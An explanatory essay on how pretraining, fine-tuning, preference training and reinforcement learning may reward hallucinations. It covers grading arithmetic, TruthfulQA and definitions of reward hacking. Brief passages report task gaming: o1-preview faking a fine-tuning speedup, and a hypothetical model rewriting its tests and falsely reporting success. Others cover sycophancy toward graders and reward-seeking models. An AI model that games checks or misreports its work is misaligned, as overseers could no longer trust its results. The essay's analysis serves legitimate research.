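# Do training incentives reinforce hallucination? Rewarded errors and mere mistakes in language models

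## How language models are trained and what a hallucination is

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods as though they were facts. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to reply with just the day and month if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The model could have answered "I don't know" each time, and the words "if you know" in the prompt implied that this was acceptable.

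How an answer like this survives training depends on what the training optimises, and that changes from one stage to the next.

### What each stage optimises

The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the institute, unlike most companies, publishes how it trains its models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and the intermediate models from every stage of training.

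Training starts with pretraining. The model runs through an enormous body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training signal is the likelihood of the text that actually follows, which developers usually write as a loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text from the training distribution $p$, and $\hat p(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to it, the product of its next-token probabilities. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the Kalai paper, points out that the data have no true or false labels either. Olmo 3 was trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then in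 two much shorter stages, first on text chosen for mathematics, code and question answering and then on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had little training in responding to users.

Everything after that is post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT uses the same likelihood objective on example answers to prompts. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that reasons before it answers, the examples were about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). SFT trains a model to imitate its examples, so if an example answer contains a fact that the base model never learned, the loss still falls when the model learns to state it.

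Next comes preference training, which works from comparisons between answers. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and developers fit a separate reward model to their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the fit usually assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

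so that a bigger gap in score means a more lopsided preference. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without drifting too far from where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that drops the separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model, and a simple classification loss does the work.

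What DPO optimises therefore depends on who or what picked the winners. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a large batch of Olmo 3 preference pairs in which the winner came from Qwen3-32B and the loser from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B. It is reasonable to expect the larger model's answers to be better on average, but choosing winners this way does not check whether any particular claim in them is true.

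The last common stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program grades the responses. For arithmetic, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one, and for code, it runs the response against tests. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) defines the reward as 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. This is the only stage in which correctness directly enters the training signal, and only for questions that a program can check.

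The stages and their order vary between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) records that OLMo 2 ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5, another open model, had its reinforcement learning before DPO, and one line of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. A habit in the finished model could therefore have come from any stage, and without saved checkpoints to narrow it down, one could easily blame the wrong one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that in Olmo 3 7B, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with what the user claims) more than doubles after the DPO stage and persists through the reinforcement learning that follows.

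### How a reward changes a model

In practice, a "reward" is a number that determines how far, and in which direction, an update moves the model's probabilities, rather than something the model receives and enjoys. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same form, in which each update takes the direction that would make a given token more likely and multiplies it by a coefficient. For SFT the coefficient is always 1, so training makes every example more likely. In reinforcement learning the coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative.

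The same paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which has since become a common way to compute that coefficient. The model produces a group of $G$ answers to one question, by random sampling, so they differ. A grader scores each of them. Then each answer gets an "advantage", its distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

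Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. Four answers with rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 have advantages 1, −1, 1, −1. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the question teaches nothing. (The full method also limits the size of each step and penalises drift from a reference model.)

Only differences in reward within the group matter. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) scores correct answers +1 and incorrect ones −1. Common algorithms centre the rewards on zero, and under the GRPO formula these scores give the same advantages as 1 and 0, although −1 looks harsher. A false answer can therefore become more likely without a high absolute score, as long as it scores higher than the other answers the model happened to produce.

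Suppose a grader scores answers to the birthday question, giving 1 for the right date and 0 for anything else, and the model produces 64 answers, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*. One answer is correct by luck, 50 are wrong dates and 13 are "I don't know". The correct date gets an advantage of about +7.9, while each wrong date and each "I don't know" gets −0.13. If no answer is correct, all 64 advantages are zero, and the rewards don't make the invented dates more or less likely. If all 64 answers were blind guesses spread evenly over the year, none would be correct about 84% of the time.

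The method also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a solution contains a false statement but ends with the right number, the false statement gets as much credit as the rest. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which would help here but requires a grader that can judge steps. Whether an answer is true affects the update only through the grader's score. *Probe with Participation Trophies* replaces the grader with a fair coin flip for every answer, which gives correct and incorrect answers the same chance of reward, and the update is still calculated in exactly the same way.

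### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI defines it in nearly the same words. This definition excludes misspellings, gibberish, fiction that a user asked for, and guesses that the model marks as guesses. Some researchers instead define hallucination as output without grounding in the training data or the prompt, which would also include a guess that happens to be true. Neither definition specifies a cause or requires that the model believe anything or mean to deceive.

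Some hallucinations, called intrinsic, contradict the prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. Other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The correct answer is 1, which can be found by counting the letters in the prompt. The models get this wrong partly because they process the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

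Extrinsic hallucinations, such as the false birthdays, contradict facts about the world. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give another example. They asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three wrong answers: a statistical bandwidth, an investment fund and a group-buying scheme. A grader can catch a contradiction of the prompt by reading the prompt, but needs a reference answer or a search to catch a false birthday. Without either, the grader can only judge how the answer looks.

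Abstention means declining to answer, most simply by saying "I don't know". A model can also abstain by asking for more context, which would have been the sensible reply in the PGGB case.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of being right. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. A language model's confidence may be a percentage it writes out or the probability it assigns to an answer internally, and the two can differ. Base models' internal probabilities tend to be well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and clearly less so after reinforcement learning. Those questions had four options, so the charts are weak evidence about open questions with hundreds of possible answers.

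A model can be well calibrated and still hallucinate, so good calibration is not a kind of honesty. For example, a model might give each of the 365 possible birthdays a probability of 1/365, then output one at random without expressing doubt. Its internal probabilities match its success rate perfectly, but it hallucinates 364 times out of 365. Conversely, Kalai and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that a model that always answers correctly while stating 0% confidence never hallucinates but has the worst possible calibration error.

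### Accuracy, error rate and abstention rate

When a question has one right answer, a response can be correct, wrong or an abstention. Accuracy, the error rate and the abstention rate are the shares of all questions with each result, so they add up to 100%. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the other responses were wrong and how many were abstentions.

The 2026 paper and OpenAI's post both report results for two small OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The results come from separate runs, and the post calls the newer model gpt-5-thinking-mini.

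| Run | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues (2026) | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Kalai and colleagues (2026) | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| OpenAI (2025) | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI (2025) | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Both times, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but in the 2026 run it also gave more than three and a half times as many false answers. Of the questions it attempted, o4-mini got 21% right, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini, so anyone who had to rely on the answers would want GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy.

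The abstention rate is also easy to change. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that wrong answers carried no penalty and to make its best guess, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction, and its error rate rose by 55.9 points. So most of the gap in errors between the two models came from how often each one answered, and very little from how many questions each could answer correctly. This is a single test with short questions, but it is evidence that a high hallucination rate reflects more than ignorance.

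### Does training fail, or does it pay?

DeepSeek-V3 had been through post-training when it produced those three birthdays. Either its training discouraged such answers without eliminating them, in which case they are mistakes, or some part of the training reinforced them, in which case they are rewarded errors. The explanation may well differ from one false output to the next, and proponents of the three main views disagree mostly about which kind is more common.

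On one view, hallucinations are errors of knowledge and statistics that pretraining produces wherever facts follow no learnable pattern or the model represents them poorly, and that later stages of training only partly remove. On a second view, which Kalai and colleagues combine with the first, hallucinations survive because models are graded by accuracy, so a guess sometimes earns a point and an abstention never does. On a third view, hallucinations arise because people, reward models and automated judges are sometimes fooled into scoring a convincing falsehood above an honest answer. This risk is consistent with *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on post-training, which lists answers that sound confident but are no more helpful among the signs of a model gaming its reward.

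## What makes a false output rewarded rather than merely wrong

Whether training rewarded a false output depends on how its score in training compares with that of the best honest alternative open to the model. The score is likelihood in pretraining and a grader's reward in reinforcement learning. The best honest alternative is the correct answer if the model can produce it, and otherwise an abstention or a guess marked as a guess. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday, the best honest alternative was probably "I don't know".

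A false output is a rewarded falsehood if it scores higher than the honest alternative. It is rewarded guessing if it receives no reward but guessing on that kind of question still scores higher on average than abstaining, because some guesses are right. If neither is true, the output is a mistake, which training discourages or at least does not reinforce.

Whether a false output is a mistake, rewarded guessing or a rewarded falsehood depends on the training signal as well as the output. Suppose a model wrongly gives someone's birthday as 3 July. In pretraining on accurate biographies, this is a mistake, because the text contains a different date and the loss falls as the model moves probability towards that date. Under binary grading (1 for a correct answer, 0 for everything else), it is rewarded guessing, although the advantage is small, since a blind guess at a birthday scores 1/365 on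 average and an abstention scores 0. If the grader can't look up the date and scores definite answers higher, it is a rewarded falsehood. A model that went through all three kinds of training could give the same wrong date for any of these reasons, or for several at once.

### Eight answers to a hard question

Suppose that during reinforcement learning a model answers a hard question eight times. One answer is correct, five are wrong and two are "I don't know". The table shows each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the group's mean, under three graders. It leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which doesn't change the signs or the order.

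| Grader | Group mean | Correct answer | Each wrong answer | Each abstention | Average over the six guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 | +0.04 |
| +1 if correct, −1 if wrong, 0 for abstaining | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.17 |
| 1 for any confident answer, 0 for abstaining | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

Binary grading treats a wrong answer and an abstention identically, so no single wrong answer gains anything. But the six guesses have a combined advantage of +0.25 and the two abstentions have −0.25. All eight answers come from the same weights, so an update that makes the correct answer more likely can also strengthen whatever it shares with the other guesses, including the habit of giving an answer at all. On this particular question, repeated training would probably just teach the model the answer. The harm comes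 on the next hard question, where the model has learned to answer without learning what the answer is. The arithmetic only gives the direction of the pressure, and how far the habit spreads is a matter for experiment. (Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under binary grading, whatever the model's beliefs.)

Taking a point off for each wrong answer reverses the result. Abstaining now gains 0.5 and the guesses lose 0.17 on average. But if four of the six guesses were correct, guessing would earn an average of 0.33 and abstaining still 0, so the two wrong answers would be rewarded guesses. This scoring favours guessing whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Rewarded guessing is therefore not always a defect in the grader, since a developer may have decided that two right answers justify one wrong one.

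The third grading method doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so all six confident answers get the same advantage of 0.25. These advantages don't depend on any guess being correct. They would have been the same if all six had been wrong, whereas binary grading would have given every output an advantage of zero.

A grader that scores correct answers above wrong ones can also have this effect. If it gave 1 for the correct answer, 0.5 for a convincing wrong one and 0 for an abstention, the group mean would be about 0.44, and each wrong answer would still score 0.06 above the mean. Something like this may happen in practice. Kalai and colleagues concluded that the rubric for WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model scores responses from 1 to 10, may place "I don't know" below a fair response that contains a hallucination. WildBench is an evaluation, so its scores would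 reinforce such responses only if developers trained models against them or against a similar rubric.

### Imitative falsehoods and TruthfulQA

Pretraining can also reward a falsehood, even though it has no grader in the usual sense. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) gave two possible reasons why a language model states something false. One is that it hasn't learned its training distribution well enough. When they asked GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, to multiply 1241 by 123, it answered 14812 instead of 152,643. GPT-3 had failed to generalise from the multiplication in its data, and nothing in the training objective favoured the wrong number. The other possible reason is that the training objective favours the false answer. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, which people often write. They called such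 answers imitative falsehoods, defined as false answers with high likelihood on the training distribution.

Suppose 70% of the texts that address the mirror question give the superstition and 30% give the facts. A model that reproduces those proportions has an average loss of 0.61 on that choice. A model that gives the facts a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 3.23, because it gives the superstition a probability of only 0.01. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving the superstition 70% of the time. If a developer then always takes the most probable answer, as Lin and colleagues roughly did by taking the most probable token at each step, the model gives the superstition every time.

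By the score-comparison test, an imitative falsehood is rewarded and the failed multiplication is a mistake. Kalai and colleagues list imitative falsehoods under "garbage in, garbage out", among the statistical causes of hallucination. That label describes the data fairly, but it obscures the fact that a better learner would make the failed multiplication less often and the mirror error more often, at least when nothing else in the text indicates which kind of answer to expect.

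Lin and colleagues predicted from this difference that larger models would make fewer errors of the multiplication kind and more imitative ones. Their benchmark, also called TruthfulQA, has 817 questions in 38 categories, which they wrote to elicit common misconceptions. They judged the answers by hand. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed, and they recorded separately whether each answer was informative. The results for GPT-3 follow, with the last column obtained by subtraction.

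| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 58.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 67.0% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 76.2% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 79.4% |

Truthfulness fell with size, as predicted, but much of the fall came from the small models giving answers that were true but uninformative. The smallest GPT-3, for example, answered the mirror question by saying that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. The share of answers that were both true and informative was slightly higher for the largest model than for the smallest. So the results in the table at least partly reflect larger models addressing the question more often, which gives them more opportunities to be wrong. A multiple-choice version removes this problem because the model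 has to pick from a list, and there too the larger models did worse than the smaller ones in the same family. That result is better evidence for imitation, although none of the models did significantly better than random guessing.

The questions might also simply have been hard for GPT-3. Lin and colleagues had tried their first batch on the 175-billion-parameter model and thrown out the questions it consistently got right. They kept the remaining 437 and added 380 that they hadn't tried on the model. On these 380, GPT-3's average truth score fell from 0.38 at the smallest size to 0.26 at 6.7 billion parameters, then rose slightly to 0.28 at the largest. Most of the decline therefore remains without the filtering, but the drop from 6.7 billion parameters to the largest size doesn't.

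Lin and colleagues' best control was a set of matched questions. They changed one to three words in each original question so that it kept its form but became ordinary trivia or common sense. If odd phrasing had caused the errors, the matched questions should have produced many errors too. Instead, truthfulness on the matched questions improved with size in every family of models, and the largest GPT-3 did well on them. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference. They conceded that a weakness tied to meaning rather than wording would be harder to rule out.

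The inverse scaling trend no longer holds. The later version of Lin and colleagues' paper already reported that new models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI improved again at the largest sizes. Lin and colleagues thought this improvement was very slow. A straight-line projection gave an InstructGPT model with $10^{20}$ parameters a multiple-choice score of only 48%, against 95% for a human. They expected actual progress to be faster, and it was. By January 2025, the most capable models often scored highest, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to a human on a new two-choice version, according to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025). Post-training explains part of this, because chat models did substantially better than base models of similar ability. But the inverse trend had ended for base models too, although the 2025 paper leaves open whether this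 also holds when base models write their own answers.

The improvement in base models is hard to reconcile with the simple view that a better imitator must repeat more misconceptions. One possible explanation is that a larger model is better at identifying the kind of text it is continuing. The mirror question has different answers in a careful reference page and a collection of superstitions, and a model that can tell them apart will reduce its loss by giving the facts in the first and the superstition in the second. If so, likelihood can still favour a falsehood, depending on the prompt.

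Critics have also found that the multiple-choice scores partly measure something other than truthfulness. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. This was possible partly because several wrong options often paraphrased one another, so the odd one out was likely to be correct. Evans and colleagues made the two-choice version in response. Nearly all models did better on it than on the longer lists, which suggests that the extra options hadn't helped them much.

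A classifier can also beat chance on the two-choice version without seeing the questions. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit from September 2026, trained one on six features of the answers' wording, such as length, hedging and negation. It identified the true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. After the audit removed the most revealing pairs, leaving 476 of the 790, the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2% and the ranking of 14 open models stayed much the same. *HalluLens* (2025) warns that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date.

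A high multiple-choice score is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped imitating misconceptions, because the model could instead have learned what a true answer usually looks like. This does not invalidate the original comparison, in which people judged answers that the models had written.

### Reward hacking

When a grader's scores come apart from what the developers wanted, researchers usually talk about reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They use the term for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A policy, written $\pi$, is a way of behaving, which for a language model means the probabilities it gives to possible answers, and $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected score. Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies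 if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

In words, moving from one policy to the other improves one score and worsens the other.

The eight-answer example fits this definition if binary grading is the proxy and the scoring with +1, −1 and 0 is what the developers care about. A model that always guesses and is right one time in six averages 0.17 on the proxy, while a model that always abstains scores 0. On the developers' scoring, the guesser averages −0.67 and the abstainer still scores 0. So a proxy can be hackable even when its checks are perfectly accurate, if it leaves out something that matters, in this case the penalty for being wrong.

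Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show how hard it is to safely leave things out of a reward function. A household values three clean rooms equally. If the robot earns reward for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no plan that earns more reward gives the household fewer clean rooms. If it earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the household gets one clean room instead of two. They then prove that when the robot can choose among its plans at random, with any probabilities, almost no proxy (a reward that stands in for what the household values) is safe. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem: on a large enough set of policies, two reward functions that each distinguish between policies are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically.

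Skalse and colleagues count a grader as hackable if some change to the model could raise the proxy score and lower the true score. They call their definitions conservative because they make no assumption about whether training will find that change. Language models choose answers with continuously adjustable probabilities, so nearly every practical grader is hackable in this sense, and hackability is weak evidence about any particular hallucination.

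Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It starts from a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when the policy that is best for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. In the eight-answer example, the starting model gets −0.5 under the developers' scoring. If training only teaches it to stop abstaining, its score falls to −0.67, which counts as hacking. If training also teaches it enough to get 30% of its answers right, its score rises to −0.4, which doesn't count, even though abstaining would have scored 0 and binary grading still rewarded guessing. A model can therefore improve overall while training still rewards its remaining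 errors, which is probably common for hallucination.

The term "reward hacking" is now also used for a rather different behaviour. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum essay, separates misspecified-reward exploitation from task gaming. In misspecified-reward exploitation, reinforcement learning strengthens a behaviour that the developers would have preferred the reward function not to score highly. The essay's example is sycophancy, where the reward model favours flattery more than anyone intended. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task set in the prompt to do well on a measure of success it is aware of. In one such case, the evaluation group METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The model changed the script to copy the reference model and add random noise to the weights, so that fine-tuning would appear to have happened.

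Rewarded errors exploit a flaw in the reward function, so diagnosing one requires knowing the reward function that trained the model. Watching the finished model cheat isn't enough. For example, a model may rewrite the tests for its own code and then falsely report that everything passes. This is clearly task gaming, and training may have rewarded it. But according to the essay, task gaming can also arise after training in which every outcome label was correct, or when persistence that a model learned on sound tasks carries over to tasks it can't do. In either case, the false report isn't evidence of a faulty reward.

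The essay also objects to extending the idea of a misspecified reward to pretraining, since any bad behaviour could then be described as exploitation. The score-comparison test avoids this problem because it counts a false output as rewarded only if it scored better than the honest one. GPT-3's wrong multiplication answer didn't, while the claim about seven years of bad luck plausibly did, even though both came from the same training objective. Still, the objection is a good reason not to call imitative falsehoods reward hacking without explanation, because most readers will assume that reinforcement learning was involved.

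### Signs of a rewarded error, and how they mislead

Few people outside the companies that train language models can see the scores that shaped a model, so researchers look for indirect signs. For example, if a grader rewards false outputs, they should become more common as training against that grader continues. Skalse and colleagues describe the typical curve from earlier experiments, in which the proxy reward and the true reward rise together for a while, then the true reward collapses as the proxy keeps rising.

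Training also changes many other things, however. Answers may get longer and so contain more claims that could be wrong. The model may also become more willing to follow instructions, which is why Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, concedes that instruction-following alone could explain a rise in invented references after post-training. Hallucinations can even increase without a grader. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them. An error rate that doesn't rise can mislead too. As a model learns more answers, it has less to guess about, so its errors may become rarer even though guessing is still rewarded on every question it can't answer.

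Lin and colleagues relied on growth with scale as the sign of a rewarded error, but later work suggests that this sign can mislead. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models, with up to 540 billion parameters, on eleven other tasks where performance had worsened with scale. On six of the tasks, performance fell up to a certain size and then rose again. The paper attributes this to an easier, distracting task within each one, which mid-sized models are good enough to attempt and only the largest can ignore. A decline of that kind is a stage in learning, and the training objective may discourage it throughout. However, *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that on some of the tasks that recovered, the largest models still did worse than the smallest. Rewarded errors also don't have to grow with scale. Naboulsi relays a finding by Ren and colleagues (2026) that weaker models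 take more invalid shortcuts on science problems, presumably because they have fewer valid ways to reach the answer.

A third sign is that false outputs cluster where the grader can't check them. This sign applies only to rewarded falsehoods, not to rewarded guessing, because a grader with a perfect answer key still rewards guessing if it gives no credit for abstaining. But facts that are hard to check also tend to be obscure, and therefore hard to learn. Errors about the dates of minor court cases could cluster either because the grader can't verify the dates or because the model never learned them. Separating these causes would require questions of equal difficulty that differ only in whether the grader can verify the answers, and these are hard to write.

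False answers that persist when the model can do better look like more direct evidence. If a model gives the right answer in one setting and a false one in another, ignorance can't be the whole explanation. In TruthfulQA, a prompt that encouraged truthful answers raised GPT-3's share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1%, so many of its falsehoods under the standard prompt were avoidable. But the share that was both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. The prompt mostly made GPT-3 less committal and brought out little extra knowledge.

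The score-comparison test must therefore specify whether "could do better" means giving the correct answer or abstaining. A model may also show an ability under one prompt but not another for reasons unrelated to reward. DeepSeek-R1 can count the Ds in DEEPSEEK because it spells the word out first, and a model that answers immediately may be unable to. Lin and colleagues declined to say when a model "knows" an answer because they saw no systematic way to decide whether it could produce that answer under different conditions.

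Each of the four signs can appear without a rewarded error and be missing when there is one. A more informative test is to change the scores and retrain the same starting model on the same questions. If false outputs rise and fall with the scores they receive, the reward was at least part of the cause.

### Why a rewarded error need not be a lie

In ordinary usage, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that someone else will believe it. Deception is broader, since people can also deceive with true statements, but it still usually involves an aim. The score-comparison test requires neither belief nor aim. Suppose two models both wrongly answer "3 July", but only the first has the correct date represented somewhere in its network. The grader gives both answers the same score, and the update strengthens them equally. The rewarded falsehood may involve something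 like a lie in the first model but can't in the second, and the reward doesn't show which model one has.

A language model can respond to an incentive without knowing about it. Words such as "incentive" and "pays" make this easy to forget, because people who respond to incentives generally know about them. Reinforcement learning works much like breeding for a trait, whether or not the model represents the grader. Imitative falsehoods don't involve a grader.

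Conversely, a model could assert something that it represents as false even though no training signal favoured that assertion, for instance because a habit from one kind of task carried over to another. Such an output would be closer to a lie than a rewarded guess is, but it wouldn't be a rewarded error.

Naboulsi likewise says the citation study makes no claim of strategic deception or deceptive alignment (roughly, a model that behaves well in training to protect aims of its own). Both would require the model to represent a difference between what it believes and what it reports and to act on it, and counting false outputs can't show that it does.

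The distinction would be less clear for a model that worked out how its grader assigns scores and cared about scoring well. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* calls such a model a reward seeker, and its author knew of none. Naboulsi describes a possible case, in which Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 environments they had identified as open to reward hacking. They describe the resulting model as expressing a motivation to get high reward, and they flagged sycophancy towards the grader in 27% of episodes. The experiment is evidence that training can produce something like a reward seeker, but it is much weaker evidence about why an ordinary chatbot invents a birthday, because the environments were chosen for being exploitable.

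## The view that hallucinations are errors of knowledge and statistics

A base model states falsehoods before any grader has scored it, and it errs most on facts that its training text rarely mentions. Kalai and colleagues note that language models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many documents give it. Most other people's birthdays appear once, perhaps in an obituary, or not at all. On this view, a hallucination is an ordinary statistical error of the kind any method makes when it has too little data, and it can occur without ever having been rewarded.

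Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no false statements, which rules out the easy explanation that models repeat falsehoods from it. They then have to show why a model trained only on true statements would produce false ones. Some models make no errors, such as one that always outputs "I don't know" or one that recites training documents at random, but these fit the distribution of text badly. The reciter, for example, gives zero probability to every true document outside its training set. A model that matched the distribution exactly would also make no errors, but it would need an impractical amount of data. The claim therefore has to be about models that fit the text well but not perfectly.

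### From generating text to classifying it

The proof compares generating text with a yes-or-no task. A finite set of plausible texts consists of valid texts, $\mathcal V$, and errors, $\mathcal E$. The training distribution $p$ gives all its probability to valid texts. The error rate of the model $\hat p$, written err, is the total probability it gives to errors.

In the second task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, someone flips a fair coin. On heads they draw a text from $p$, which is always valid. On tails they pick one of the errors, each with equal probability. A classifier then has to decide whether the text is valid. Any language model can do this job without more training if it answers "valid" whenever

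$$\hat p(x) > \frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}$$

and "error" otherwise, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of possible errors. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share of texts that it classifies wrongly. Then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta .$$

The middle term is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta = |\hat p(\mathcal A) - p(\mathcal A)|$, is the gap between the probability that the model gives to $\mathcal A$, the set of texts above the threshold, and the probability of $\mathcal A$ in the training distribution.

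The factor of 2 arises from both kinds of mistake the classifier can make. It accepts an error when the model gives that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$. The error appears in the classification task with probability $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$, so the model generates it more than twice as often as the task presents it. The classifier rejects valid texts when the model gives each of them a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$. Suppose these texts make up 30% of the training distribution. They then account for 15 percentage points of misclassification, because half of the task's examples come from that distribution. The model also places 30% of its own probability, to within $\delta$, on texts at or below the threshold. The valid texts there can hold at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ of that probability, since each has at most $1/|\mathcal E|$, so the rest must fall on errors.

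A single birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose one date is true and 364 are false, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is wrong only about the true one, which makes $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ one half. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The lower bound on the error rate is therefore 99.725%, and the actual rate is 99.726%.

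### Why δ is small after pretraining

If $\delta$ could be large, the inequality would allow a model with no errors at all. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps it small. Suppose the developers multiplied the probability of every text in $\mathcal A$ by a factor $s$ and rescaled everything to add up to 1. Apart from a constant, the loss would become

$$\mathcal L(s) = -\,p(\mathcal A)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(\mathcal A)\bigr).$$

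The slope of the loss at $s=1$ is $\hat p(\mathcal A) - p(\mathcal A)$, and its absolute value is $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, some other value of $s$ lowers the loss, so training hasn't finished. For example, if the model gives these texts 50% of its probability and the training distribution gives them 60%, setting $s$ to 1.5 removes the mismatch and cuts the loss by about 0.02.

This argument assumes a model that is at a minimum of its loss and flexible enough to make the adjustment, and real networks may only come close. But $\delta$ is easy to measure by comparing the share of training texts above the threshold with the share of the model's own outputs above it. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration because it concerns a single threshold. Even a model that knows nothing and gives every text the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero.

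### Facts that appear only once

The inequality becomes a prediction once $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ can be estimated. For facts that follow no pattern, the estimate comes from Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which borrowed a method from Alan Turing. The method uses the share of things seen exactly once to estimate how much is still unseen. Suppose a collector has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species caught so far. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species the collector hasn't caught before is then estimated at about 20%.

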